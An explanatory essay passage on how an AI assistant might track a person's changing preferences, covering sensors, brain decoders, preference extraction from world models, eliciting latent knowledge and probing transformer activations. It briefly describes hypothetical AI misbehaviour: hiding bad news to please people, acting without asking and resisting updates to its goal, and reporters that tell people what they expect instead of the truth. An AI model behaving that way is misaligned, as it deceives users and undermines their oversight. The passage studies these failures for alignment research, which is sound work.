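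Xu and colleagues tested 18 methods for detecting students with at least mild depressive symptoms. The methods could "barely generalize" to other years and groups of students. The best one improved on the baseline by 15.9% in balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with and without symptoms, but Xu and colleagues still considered it far from practical use. Short sleep and frequent phone use at night were among the signals most strongly related to depression, but their correlations with it were only slightly above 0.1. The study is from 2022, and newer methods may do better.

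The pandemic shows how a signal's meaning can change. Students who were more depressed tended to move around less. In the 2020 and 2021 data, the daily step count was nearly half what it had been before. A detector trained in 2019 that relied on steps could have wrongly flagged students as depressed because of a lockdown. A news feed would have helped more than a better step counter, as long as the detector could use the news to reinterpret the steps.

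Even a perfect mood detector would not be enough for the assistant to know what Ana wants. Depression scores measure how someone has felt over days or weeks. One person who feels low might cancel a trip, while another might book one to cheer herself up.

### What a better sensor would still miss

Brain data leaves the same gap between a signal and a preference. A recording may show that Ana is agitated when she thinks about the airport, but she could be excited or afraid. Even a perfect measurement of fear wouldn't show that she wants to cancel.

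Much of what will affect Ana's choice isn't active in her mind at any given moment. She may know that her passport expires in May but not think about it until she sees the travel dates. A recording of her brain activity at breakfast might not show this knowledge, even if it determines what she does at lunch.

Kunz and colleagues found that even an active memory can be hard to detect. One participant memorised three arrows and then moved a joystick in the same directions. While she was remembering the arrows, decoders could detect each direction from one brain area. The decoders did no better than chance when the directions came as a line drawing, which the researchers expected her to remember as an image. In another test with the arrows, the signal was stronger when she remembered them in words than when she pictured them. So the same electrodes can pick up one person's plans and miss another's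 because the two people think differently.

Sensors also can't record how Ana would react to something she hasn't heard yet. If an airline announces a strike while she is asleep, an assistant that has to decide before she wakes up must predict her reaction, because she hasn't had one. More complete recordings of her sleeping brain would help only if the assistant could use them to simulate how her brain would respond, as an emulation would. Otherwise it has to rely on what it knows about how she usually reacts to such news.

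### The cost of constant recording

Constant recording would take away much of Ana's privacy, and the microphone would also record her sister, who may not have agreed to it. Brain recordings could also reveal inner speech. Kunz and colleagues found that a decoder trained only on attempted speech could pick up inner speech at rates above chance in every participant they tested. They developed two protections against this: training the decoder to ignore inner speech, and keeping it locked until the user silently says a keyword. The system in Card and colleagues' study has an optional privacy mode that stops the recording.

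These protections suit a communication device, whose user wants to share some thoughts and keep others private, much better than an assistant meant to track changes of mind. They block the thoughts that Ana hasn't chosen to share. If she switches off the microphone for a difficult call with her sister, the model may miss the conversation most likely to change her plans. Even in the GLOBEM study, on average 14.5% of the location data were missing because of flat batteries, failed transfers, withdrawn permissions and similar problems.

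Recording may also change what it measures. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) describes how users of speech implants see the decoder's output and adapt their behaviour and brain activity to it. If the decoder adapts at the same time, user and decoder can end up "chasing" each other. Ana might adapt too if she learned that dreading the airport could get her trip cancelled. She might try to suppress the dread or avoid looking at the weather, and then the readings would no longer relate to her wishes in the way the model had learned.

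### Sensors that help decide when to ask

The best reply to these objections is that sensors only have to improve a model that already has a lot of information about Ana. They don't have to reveal her preferences by themselves. For example, a reading that is too unreliable to justify cancelling a trip may still be a good reason to ask her about it.

Suppose again that Ana said yesterday she wants to go, and that her chance of changing her mind overnight was 0.1. This morning the assistant asks her only if the sensor gives a "no", and she answers truthfully. Otherwise it assumes she still wants to go.

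| Accuracy of the sensor | Chance of asking | Chance of being right | Chance of being right if it asked equally often at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 99% | 92% |
| 80% | 26% | 98% | 93% |
| 60% | 42% | 96% | 94% |

An accurate sensor makes questions much more useful because the assistant asks them on the right days. With a sensor that is right 60% of the time, Ana has to answer far more questions, and the result is hardly better than choosing the days at random. Judging by GLOBEM, phones and wristbands are probably closer to the 60% sensor for a wish this specific. Brain recordings might do better one day, but so far the accurate ones require surgery and decode words the person is trying to say.

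The reply is most convincing for environment sensors. A log of Ana's notifications, messages and calendar would reveal many causes of her changes of mind without a scanner or any decoding of thoughts. The assistant would still have to work out what each entry means for her. To use a notice about an airport strike, for instance, it has to know how strikes affect flights and how Ana feels about long delays. An imitation model could learn this only from times when she faced something similar, whereas a world model could combine the notice with everything else it has learned about airports and about her.

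## How could a person's current preferences be extracted from a world model?

The commenter who replied to Wyeth proposed extracting the person from a world model instead. An AI that learns to predict its observations, in surroundings that include Ana, has to learn something about her anyway. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict what it will observe in a world that contains the person.
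2. Locate the part of the model that represents her.
3. Read from that part what she now believes and wants.
4. Repeat the reading, and if necessary the search, each time the model updates.

Only the first step resembles what developers routinely do. The commenter accepted that the whole procedure is harder than imitation and probably also requires new algorithms for continual learning.

### Knowing what Ana knows

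Suppose a weather service sends an alert to Ana's phone before every storm and at no other time, and she reads 90% of the alerts. The assistant can't see her phone. But its world model follows the air pressure and the shipping forecast, and this morning it gives a storm a probability of 0.95. The probability that Ana knows about the storm is then

0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855

She cancels her ferry whenever she has read an alert, so the probability that she has read one is also the probability that she will cancel. The assistant has this probability before she acts. If storms come on 30% of days, an imitation model that is given neither alerts nor weather data can learn only that she cancels on 27% of all days.

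Developers could give the imitation model the forecast as an extra input, and with enough records it would reach about 0.855 too. The two models differ when something new happens, such as the alert service breaking down and the AI reading about it in the news. A world model that represents how alerts reach Ana can lower the probability that she knows to almost zero. The imitation model has no records of such a day, so it still predicts that she will cancel. The commenter expected an AI to use everything it knows about physics, psychology and neuroscience in its model of the person, and expected that model to keep improving as the AI learned more about the world.

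A world model can also represent the weather separately from Ana's beliefs about it. Suppose the service is working normally and she writes to her sister that she is packing sun cream. She would write this with probability 0.02 if she had read an alert and 0.5 if she hadn't. That leaves three possibilities:

| | Before the message | Times the chance of the message | After the message |
|---|---|---|---|
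| Storm coming, and she knows | 0.855 | 0.017 | 0.19 |
| Storm coming, and she doesn't know | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.53 |
| No storm coming | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.28 |

It is now more likely than not that a storm is coming and Ana hasn't heard. An assistant that copies her would keep the ticket, as she would, but one that can read her beliefs separately from her wants would warn her.

Like imitation, extraction can't recover a preference that leaves no trace in the AI's observations. Training for prediction also does little to make a model represent parts of the person's mind that barely affect what it observes.

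### Finding concepts inside the model

The number 0.855 won't have a label in a trained network, and it may not be in one place, since networks can spread one quantity over many neurons. Ontology identification is the problem of finding which parts of the model correspond to which things and concepts.

In the dialogue *Towards building blocks of ontologies*, the researcher Daniel C explains that we can't tell what a neuron represents from its activation alone, because that depends on how the network computes the activation from its inputs and how later neurons use it. But an interpreter can't study the whole network every time. He therefore looks for units that carry enough of this information for someone to interpret each one on its own, and calls them relationally complete.

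In the simplest version, a unit is a pair (f, x), where x is a value and f is the function that produced it. The pair stands for all the inputs that would have given the same value:

{a : f(a) = x}

Anyone who can interpret the inputs can therefore interpret the pair. Daniel C assumes that the AI's raw sensory inputs need no further explanation, then builds up from them in layers. Each unit has to record only its direct inputs, since those come with their own histories. In Ana's case, the value 0.855 would come with the function "chance of a storm times the share of alerts she reads" and would stand for every history of observations that makes her exactly this likely to know.

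The simple pair leaves out the order of the computations. The full version is (f, r, u, x), where r specifies which other units the model has to compute first and u describes how later units can use the value.

Alfred Harwood, another participant in the dialogue, asked how a sound could have a meaning by itself, since two people can hear the same recording when only one of them understands the language. Daniel C replied that by "meaning" he meant the set of circumstances that could have produced the sound, which is the same for both listeners. He agreed that people would still have to interpret the units correctly afterwards. For example, developers might isolate a unit in Ana's model and know exactly which observations activate it, but not know whether it represents wanting to visit her sister or feeling obliged to.

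A concept also has to remain usable as the AI learns more. People kept their concept of a chair when physicists began describing solid matter as atoms and then as quantum fields. Harwood doubted that this shows much, since modern physics describes completely different things from naive physics, even if people still use naive physics to move furniture. Daniel C replied that a new theory has to reproduce the old one's successes, so the two share information, which must contain any lasting concept. He suggested searching for the smallest set of units that reproduces the AI's observations and still does so with high accuracy after someone adds other simple units at random. If the unit for "Ana wants to go" belonged to that set, it should keep working after the AI learned new neuroscience.

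Another approach compares several world models. One model's predictions don't reveal its concepts, because a program without any recognisable parts could make the same predictions. But two models that share a concept take fewer bits to describe together than separately. If K is the length of the shortest description, M₁ first applies a shared part f₁ and then its own part f₂, and M₂ applies f₁ and then f₃, the best joint description satisfies

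K(M₁, M₂) = K(f₁) + K(f₂) + K(f₃)

For example, two models might take 1,000 bits each to describe separately but only 1,400 bits to describe together. A shared part of 600 bits and two private parts of 400 bits each would explain this. The idea extends the algorithmic Markov condition, which counts bits in the same way to find the best order for compressing a collection of strings. An advantage of this approach is that it derives the concepts instead of assuming them.

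Both approaches are still theoretical. No general method can compute K, and a part that two models share needn't be one that people care about. Some sceptics also doubt that trained networks form concepts first and then reason with them. If each layer does a little of both, there may be no clear point in the network where the concepts can be read.

### What Ana's wants refer to

Even if developers had found the right units, they would still have to work out what Ana's wants are about. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people's values depend on latent variables in their own models of the world, meaning things they infer rather than sense. For example, Ana wants her sister to be glad to see her, not just to look glad, but she can only infer that gladness from her sister's face and voice.

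Wentworth treats a person as someone who chooses the action that maximises

E[u(X) | do(action)]

Here X stands for the variables in her model, u for how much she values each state of them, and E for an average over her uncertainty. Ana can act only on this estimate, but she wants u(X) itself to be high. An AI that maximised the estimate could do so by hiding bad news from her. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks for a ranking. They rank worlds with mass graves in the news lowest, so the AI learns to prefer worlds in which mass killings don't reach the news.

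An AI that aims at the real X has to find what each variable in the person's model corresponds to in its own, more accurate model, and some may correspond to nothing. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts. In a more ordinary case, Ana might want to take the direct evening ferry, which the company withdrew last week. The assistant could understand this wish perfectly and still be unable to book the ferry. Her reason may be that she wants to arrive tonight, or that she hates changing boats. One reader of Wentworth's post added that the person's own preferences, rather than an outside rule, should decide how to resolve such a mismatch. If so, the assistant needs to know several of Ana's preferences to interpret any one of them.

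A similar circle appears when a system extends words like "healthy" to unfamiliar cases, because it seems to need some knowledge of what people value in the thing. If an operation turned a dog's whole body into its mirror image, every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its reversed chemistry couldn't use any food on Earth. An owner who asked only whether the dog would be healthy might agree to the operation. Mirroring a diamond, by contrast, would change nothing its owner cares about. The usual reply is that a translation doesn't have to cover every case. The system can flag ambiguous cases, and the AI can then choose plans whose results are clear. For Ana, this would mean finding a ferry she would plainly accept, or asking her.

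Wentworth is more hopeful about variables that follow a real pattern in the world. Even an AI with very different concepts could recognise trees, because examining one tree helps to predict others. Whether Ana knows about the storm is probably a variable of this kind, since it affects much of what she will say and do today. But her concern for people she will never meet may affect none of her choices. People care about far more than their actions can show, so an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*.

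### Finding the person and her goals

*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022), which came out of a training programme under Wentworth's supervision, describes how the parts of such an AI might fit together. It calls the person "the operator" and gives the AI these components:

- The world model predicts observations, and its training rewards nothing except accuracy. It represents the state of the world at each moment by a set of internal variables.
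- The "Agentometer" and an operator-recognition program search the world model for the operator. They output probabilities for the policy she is running, meaning the rule that connects her situation to her actions.
- The "Utiliscope" converts these into probabilities for her utility function, which scores sequences of the world model's internal states.
- The action selector searches for actions whose predicted results score highly. Developers attach it only once the utility function is good enough.

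As the world model improves, the estimate of what the operator wants should improve with it.

The Utiliscope relies on a measure of how competently a policy π pursues a possible goal U:

g(π | U) = −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well on U as π)

If only one random policy in 1,024 does as well as Ana's, g is 10. The probability of each goal then combines its simplicity with her competence at it:

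P(U | π) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) × 2^(g(π | U))

Suppose Ana's policy takes 60 bits to describe, and a random policy of n bits turns up with probability 2^(−n). Three candidate goals might compare like this:

| Possible goal | Bits to describe it | Random policies that do at least as well | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel cheaply and safely | 20 | 1 in 2^30 | 2^10 |
| Travel expensively and dangerously | 20 | nearly all | 2^(−20) |
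| Do exactly what Ana does in every situation | 60 | 1 in 2^60 | 1 |

The first goal beats the third by about 1,000 to 1, even though Ana sometimes misses a cheap fare or a storm warning. Her mistakes count in the formula as slightly lower competence because writing them into the goal would take many more bits.

This works only if Ana is competent enough. If one random policy in 2^15 did as well as hers at travelling cheaply and safely, the weight of that goal would drop to 2^(−5), and "do exactly what Ana does" would outweigh it by 32 to 1. According to the proposal, people may score so low on every goal they would endorse that the method finds a simple goal they would reject, but this is less likely than people being imperfect yet fairly good maximisers. Under the proposal, developers would adjust the balance between simplicity and competence by testing the method on simpler agents.

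The project implemented only a tiny example, with short lists of possible goals, policies and environments. The proposal has no method yet, even in principle, for listing the computations that a neural network's world model contains. Infra-Bayesian Physicalism, a theory from which the project took much of its inspiration, solves this problem in theory. The proposal's formula also requires replacing the operator's policy with random ones inside the model.

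Recognising the right agent is also difficult. A search for competent goal-seekers could instead find chess programs or evolution, which may have simpler goals than people and score higher. One commenter asked why developers couldn't just see which goals become active in the model when the AI talks to the operator. The reply was that recognition would work roughly this way, but that a search based on competence should still find the operator if the AI came to represent people in a way nobody recognises.

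By the end of the project, one contributor thought an AI with separate modules like these was unlikely to be the first to reach human-level generality. He expected a powerful search procedure to develop inside a single network trained as a whole. He and another contributor also became more worried that the world model, or the learned shortcuts in the action selector, could contain optimisers with goals of their own.

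### How readable a world model might be

Thane Ruthenis is more optimistic in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*. He argues that if people could read and edit an AI's world model, they wouldn't need to understand its plans or motives. They could keep the world model, discard the rest of the AI, and train a new decision-making system on top of it, aimed at a concept they had found in the world model.

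He thinks this is possible because many parts of an advanced AI would use the same world model. A planner must be able to look up any concept, since nobody can predict which facts a plan will need. The concepts would therefore need a consistent format, and anyone who worked out that format could read the whole model at once instead of one concept at a time. He also relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts because those concepts summarise the world efficiently.

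A unified model would greatly help the AI keep up with Ana, because news of a ferry strike should change what it expects about her mood, her messages and her plans together. Ruthenis admits that the language models of the time didn't behave like this. Researchers edited one to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it answered questions about the tower as if it were there, but it didn't mention the tower when the subject was Rome. He suspects that a unified model becomes useful only in more capable systems, or that existing systems had one and researchers had missed it.

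Ruthenis also distinguishes an AI's store of concepts from the simulations it runs with them, and he is less sure that anyone could read the simulations. He calls this part of his argument speculative. The fact that Ana dislikes rough crossings belongs in the store, but whether she feels anxious this morning is more likely to be part of a temporary simulation, which an assistant would have to read to keep its model of her up to date.

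Ruthenis's critics mostly doubt that values are concepts in the way that trees are. One objected that a model can divide up the world in several ways, depending on its training, and some of these leave out the division that people care about. The search for good goals would then have to influence how the AI learns, so it couldn't wait until the model was finished. Ruthenis conceded that "human values" might be this muddled, but thought that other targets, such as doing what the person means, should be more definite. Another commenter was very optimistic about locating chairs in a world model but pessimistic about locating values.

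### The same behaviour fits opposite preferences

Suppose the search succeeds and the AI can predict everything that Ana would do in any situation. According to Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, this still doesn't determine what she wants. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R says how good each action is for her in each situation, and the planner p turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skills, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows her policy π perfectly knows only that

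p(R) = π

For any reward function at all, some planner satisfies this equation. These four descriptions all predict that Ana will cancel whenever she hears of a storm:

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To avoid storms | She chooses sensibly |
| To sail through storms | She always chooses the worst action for her aim |
| Nothing | She cancels in storms whatever she wants |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

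More observations can't separate the descriptions because they all predict the same behaviour from Ana in every situation. Choosing the wrong one could also be serious because, whatever the AI does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help. Every pair of planner and reward that fits the policy must contain enough information to produce it, so none can be much simpler than the policy. The last two descriptions in the table add almost nothing to the policy, so they are among the simplest. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes only a few extra bits, so an account of Ana and its opposite are about equally simple.

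A sensible account probably takes more bits, since it has to include the strength of each of her biases. In one experiment, thinking about the digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible accounts are always longer. But even without that conjecture, simplicity can't rule out the opposite account.

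Extraction seems to have an advantage here, because a world model could represent how Ana's brain produces her actions as well as the actions. Armstrong later proposed basing preferences on the comparisons people make in their minds, such as between being rich and being poor, rather than on behaviour. But someone still has to decide which processes in a brain count as wanting something and which count as mistakes. If Ana panics at the harbour and goes home, even complete knowledge of the panic wouldn't settle whether it stopped her from doing what she wanted or showed that she didn't want to go.

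A commenter raised the Armstrong–Mindermann result against *Finding Goals in the World Model*. The reply was that the paper's formula favours goals that the person pursues competently. This works well against opposite goals. In the earlier example, the goal of travelling expensively and dangerously loses to its opposite by 2^30 to 1. The formula is less reliable against the goal of doing exactly what Ana does, which would win if she made enough mistakes. It also assumes that she is competent, which no observation of her behaviour could establish. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. They don't consider the problem hopeless, because people often agree about what others want. People must therefore share such assumptions, and developers might need to build in only a few. Competence is a reasonable assumption about someone buying ferry tickets, but much less so about someone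 who panics.

### Whether there is anything to find

A commenter on Armstrong's research agenda for that later proposal went further, arguing that people are clusters of atoms and have preferences only relative to some simplified description of them. On this view, Ana's preferences would exist only in the AI's model of her, so the AI would have no "actual preferences" to check its work against. Its task would be to model people as they want to be modelled.

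Armstrong suggested saying, more mildly, that people lack *consistent* preferences, and that the AI should look for a good approximation that covers the contradictions and uncertainties. Under *Finding Goals in the World Model*, another commenter proposed that the AI use what it has inferred about a person's preferences to choose how to model her. If Ana would object to a model that counts her panic as a wish, the AI should choose a different model. One of the project's contributors loved the idea but didn't know how to implement or formalise it, and the commenter hadn't formalised it either.

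If the sceptical commenter is right, no one can claim that an extraction method has found Ana's one true utility function. But a model of her can still be out of date about whether she has read the alert or whether she will be annoyed when a ticket arrives. However developers choose to summarise what she wants, the AI has to base that summary on her current state.

### Getting the answer Ana would give

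Developers could try to extract Ana's current preferences by training a program to answer questions about her from the world model's internal state, using questions whose answers they already know. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain how such a program could score perfectly in training but fail later.

In the main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence with the best-looking result. Some sequences would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake. The predictor needs information about the swap to predict the video correctly, but the video looks fine. Developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still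 in the room?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

Two kinds of reporter would pass this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's knowledge into human concepts and reports the theft. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that the diamond is safe. They give the same answers whenever people are right, so training data with only correct answers can't distinguish them. If people get 20 of 1,000 training answers wrong, the human simulator matches all 1,000 and the direct translator matches only 980, so training favours the wrong reporter.

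Developers would probably train a reporter on Ana's wishes with her own answers. Suppose she is dreading a weekend with her sister but tells everyone she would love to go, because saying anything else would be unkind. A direct translator would report that she is dreading it, while a human simulator would report that she would love to go. If training produced the human simulator, developers would have another imitation of Ana's answers instead of her preferences.

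Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to favour the direct translator and find a possible failure for each:

- Penalising complicated reporters seems promising because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of a person. But the direct translator grows as the predictor's concepts move further from ours, and eventually it becomes the more complicated of the two.
- Penalising computation may help because the direct translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. This fails if simulating the person's reasoning is cheap enough. They found this idea more hopeful than the earlier ones and couldn't rule out a set of training questions that would make it work.
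- Having AI assistants improve people's understanding would produce correct answers to harder questions. But the best predictor might not use anything like our concepts, in which case people wouldn't know how to answer questions with its help.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss another suggestion, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could pass this test by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible, and then describing it.

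Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find one plausible way it could fail. These counterexamples therefore don't show that human simulators are likely. A developer whose network isn't the worst case might get a direct translator on the first attempt, but would need some way to tell.

They also limit the problem to clear questions about the outside world, such as "Has Ana read the alert?" "Does Ana want to go?" often isn't that kind of question, so a solution might give an assistant reliable access to what she knows long before it could report what she wants. Christiano and colleagues are more optimistic about this last step, and argue that honest answers to narrow questions may be enough to define an acceptable goal for a powerful AI.

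### Extraction or CIRL?

Wyeth considered the proposal harder than imitation and replied that it is basically cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the game in which a robot learns a person's reward function while helping her. The commenter agreed that the two are similar but said that extraction relies less on the reward function and more on what becomes possible after solving ontology identification.

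A CIRL robot has to assume a planner for Ana, and in the original game her wants never change. Extraction would take both her planner and her wants from the AI's model of her mind, so if she changed her mind on Tuesday, the wants extracted that day would reflect it. But extraction replaces those assumptions with an unsolved problem, whereas developers can start collecting data for an imitation model now.

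CIRL also gives the robot a reason to ask questions, and extraction could lose this if developers set it up carelessly. A commenter on *Finding Goals in the World Model* showed how, using an AI that has to decide whether to sedate all of humanity. The same thing could happen with Ana's trip. Suppose the AI reads a 60% chance that she wants to go. A trip is worth 100 to her if she does and −100 if she doesn't, and staying at home is worth 0. Booking at once has an expected value of

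0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20

Asking her first and doing what she says has an expected value of

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60

so the AI should ask. But suppose its action selector works from a fixed copy of the reading, in which a trip is simply worth 20. Asking leads to a booking only 60% of the time, so by this measure it is worth 0.6 × 20, or 12. The AI would book without asking. It would even have a reason to prevent later readings from changing its goal.

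The commenter's remedy was to make the AI's goal point to the concept in its world model, so that the AI values whatever Ana turns out to want rather than its latest estimate of what she wants. The AI would keep the incentive to ask her that it has under CIRL, while using everything else it knows about her. But if the AI identified the wrong concept, the error would distort every later decision.

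An assistant that only books ferries could do much of its job with two variables from the world model, whether Ana has read the alert and whether she still wants to go. Developers could check both by asking her. The assistant wouldn't need a translation of everything she cares about.

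## Do today's neural networks hold a readable model of the person they are dealing with?

An assistant can report whether Ana has read an alert, or whether she still wants to go, only if its network represents these things in a form that somebody can read. While a network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have found information about users in the activations of ordinary chatbots. To judge whether this information could help an AI keep up with a person, we need to know whether it changes when the person does, whether the network uses it, and whether it describes the person accurately or only reflects how they write.

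### Filtering in a three-state machine

The clearest evidence comes from a setting where researchers can calculate the right answer. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to predict the next letter in strings from an artificial source, then checked whether its activations contained the estimate an ideal filter would compute.

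Their source was a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves between hidden states and emits a letter at each step. The main one, Mess3, has three states and three letters, and it works much like the example of Ana's trip with a third option. Suppose Ana favours the ferry, the train or staying at home. At each step she has a 90% chance of keeping her preference and a 5% chance of switching to each of the others. She then sends a letter: A for the ferry, B for the train or C for home. The letter matches her new preference 85% of the time, and each wrong letter comes up 7.5% of the time.

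An observer who knows these numbers but sees only the letters can give each hidden state a probability. These three probabilities make up the observer's belief state, η. Let T(x) be the table of probabilities for moving from one state to another while emitting the letter x. When x arrives, the new belief state is

η′ = η T(x) ÷ (the sum of the entries of η T(x))

This combines the predict and update steps of filtering. An observer might start by giving each option a probability of one third. After seeing an A, the observer gives the ferry 0.85 and the train and home 0.075 each. If a B follows, the probabilities become 0.36 for the ferry, 0.59 for the train and 0.05 for home. The belief states the observer can reach form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle.

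Shai and colleagues recorded the network's activations for every possible string of up to ten letters. Each recording, a, was a list of 64 numbers. They then looked for one linear map that would turn all of these lists into the ideal belief states b:

b ≈ W a + c

The map reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of roughly 0.02 in a probability. It worked about as well when the researchers fitted it to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the strings, the fitted points collapsed to the middle of the triangle, so the map couldn't have produced the pattern by itself.

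Mess3's belief states are a linear function of the probabilities for the next letter, so a network that represented only its next prediction would pass the same test. Shai and colleagues' results on a second source rule this out. That source repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but an observer has to remember it to predict the third. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the ideal belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). They matched distances between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

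For this second source, no single layer of the network contained the whole belief state, so Shai and colleagues had to join the activations of all the layers to read it. A developer who searched only one layer of an assistant for Ana's wishes could therefore miss information that the network holds.

### Why a letter machine is not a person

These experiments are good evidence that training for prediction can produce filtering, but the systems had only three to five hidden states. Because the researchers had designed the systems, they could calculate the ideal belief state for every string and fit the map to it, which nobody can do for Ana. Shai and colleagues add that the belief states for natural language would need more dimensions than a network's activations have. A network could hold only a compressed version, and it is unclear what the compression would discard. The researchers also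 didn't test whether the network carries out Bayesian updates or reaches similar results in some other way.

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines how transformers trained on Mess3 build the pattern. At each position, the network adds up contributions from the earlier letters, giving distant letters less weight. This first produces a different fractal, and only the final layer's output matches the ideal belief states. Giving old evidence less weight makes sense when the hidden state keeps changing, but a CIRL robot that treats Ana's wants as fixed does not do this.

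Shai and colleagues suggest that a language model treats its users somewhat like separate sources. It has to infer from the conversation both which kind of user it is dealing with and what state that user is in now. For Ana, these would be her lasting tastes and what she wants today. The researchers expect the two to show up differently in the activations, but they didn't test this.

Ana also differs from a letter machine because she can change her mind during a week in which she says nothing. In these experiments, time passes only when a new letter arrives. A network computes the same activations whenever it receives the same text, so after a silent week its estimate of her wish would be the same as when she stopped writing. The software around it could add the date, but the network would also have to use the date to lower its confidence in that estimate. The digital twins that Zhang and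 Ma studied barely changed their answers when the prompt gave a different date.

### The same pattern in ordinary language models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, repeated the experiment with six open language models that had no special training for it. Each model received strings of 20,000 letters from 40 sources, all hidden Markov models. The researchers designed 30 of the sources for the study, so these were unlikely to be in the language models' training data. To predict the letters well, a language model had to work out from the string how the source behaved and track its hidden state.

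Balcells and colleagues fitted linear probes, which are maps like the one above, to the activations. At the best layer, the probes recovered the ideal belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers had chosen sources that the models predicted nearly as well as possible, so the result doesn't show what happens with sources that a model predicts poorly.

They also tested whether the models used this information, by changing the part of the activations that the probes had identified. Predictions stayed about as good as before when the replacement represented the correct belief state, but became much worse when it represented an unrelated one. Within its small world, this reading passes all three tests, because it changes with the hidden state, the network uses it, and it is close to correct.

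The models' predictions kept improving until they had seen 5,000 to 10,000 letters, though, and Ana won't send thousands of messages about one trip. A language model presumably needs much less from her because it has already learned about people in general, but experiments with artificial sources can't measure this advantage.

For most combinations of model and source, predictors trained on the model's activations were more accurate than the model's own output, which favours reading the activations over relying on what a model says. An assistant's network might likewise contain better information about Ana than its replies show.

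### What chatbots infer about their users

Chatbots adjust their replies to cues about who is writing. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues found linear directions in the activations of several open chatbots that correspond to inferences about the user. Researchers usually find such directions by training probes on conversations labelled with attributes like age, gender or socio-economic status.

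Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, explain why high accuracy on such conversations can mislead. In earlier work, a language model was given the user's attributes and wrote the training conversations, expressing those attributes mostly through stereotypes. A probe that does well on these conversations may have learned what a language model expects a teenager or a rich person to talk about.

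Neplenbroek and colleagues therefore varied what users said about themselves separately from what they talked about. They built 14,000 simulated conversations, each with an introduction and six further rounds, and ran them with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some users began by stating an attribute, such as being 16 years old, while others gave no personal information. The users then asked about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits that were either neutral or stereotypically associated with some group.

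When the topics were neutral, the models mostly retained what users had told them. Probes on Llama 3.1 stayed above 90% accuracy for every attribute through all six rounds, while those on OLMo 2 fell to 67% for age. But stereotypical topics could override a user's own statement. In one example, a user said he was male and asked about clothing design, and Gemma 2's representation of him moved towards "female". All three models made this kind of error about gender. An assistant would make a similar mistake if it took Ana's short messages for a lack of interest in the trip, when she might only be typing on a crowded train.

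The researchers could counter the effect by pushing the activations back towards the identity the user had stated. This works because a person only has to state her gender or age once. But her wish to take the trip may change an hour after she states it, so an assistant can't keep its representation fixed at her last answer.

### Does the reading follow a change?

One small project comes close to testing this. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and probes for four age groups. Some of the probes reached 95% accuracy. In 96 synthetic conversations, a different person took over after the second message. In half of them, the user announced the change, for example when a child said that his mother was taking over the computer, and the probe switched to the new age group almost at once. In the other half, the change was unannounced,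 for example when questions about a pirate teddy bear were followed by a request for an office memo. The probe then took between zero and two further turns on average to switch, depending on the new user's age group.

The project counted turns until the probe first gave the right answer, so its results don't show whether the answer stayed right. The probe recognised adolescents immediately in every conversation, but this may partly be an accident. In one unannounced switch from a child to an adult, the probe settled on "adolescent". If mixed evidence tends to produce that answer, the probe will appear to recognise a switch to an adolescent quickly.

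The bigger problem is that a probe can pass this test without any filtering. Somebody who read only the latest message could guess that a person asking for an office memo is an adult. To show that a network keeps an estimate of Ana's wish, researchers would need to test the probe on messages unrelated to that wish. Suppose she writes on Monday that she can't wait for the trip, and on Tuesday she asks how to remove a wine stain. A filter would still give a high probability that she wants to go, while a probe that responds only to the latest message would have no evidence about the trip.

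A probe's reading can also change because the network has started representing the same information differently. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a network may represent information as factual early in a conversation and as non-factual later, or the reverse. General knowledge mostly kept its representation, while information relevant to the conversation could change. Pushing the activations in a given direction could also have very different effects at different points in the conversation. So if a probe for Ana's wish moves from "go" to "stay", her wish may have changed, or the direction it reads may no longer mean what it meant when developers trained the probe. Speech decoders for brain implants have a similar problem when brain signals drift, but with a network, developers can at least test the probe at many points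 in a conversation before relying on it.

### Emotions, beliefs and goals

Age and gender hardly change from day to day. An assistant needs to follow what Ana feels, believes and wants, and researchers have done less work on reading these from a network.

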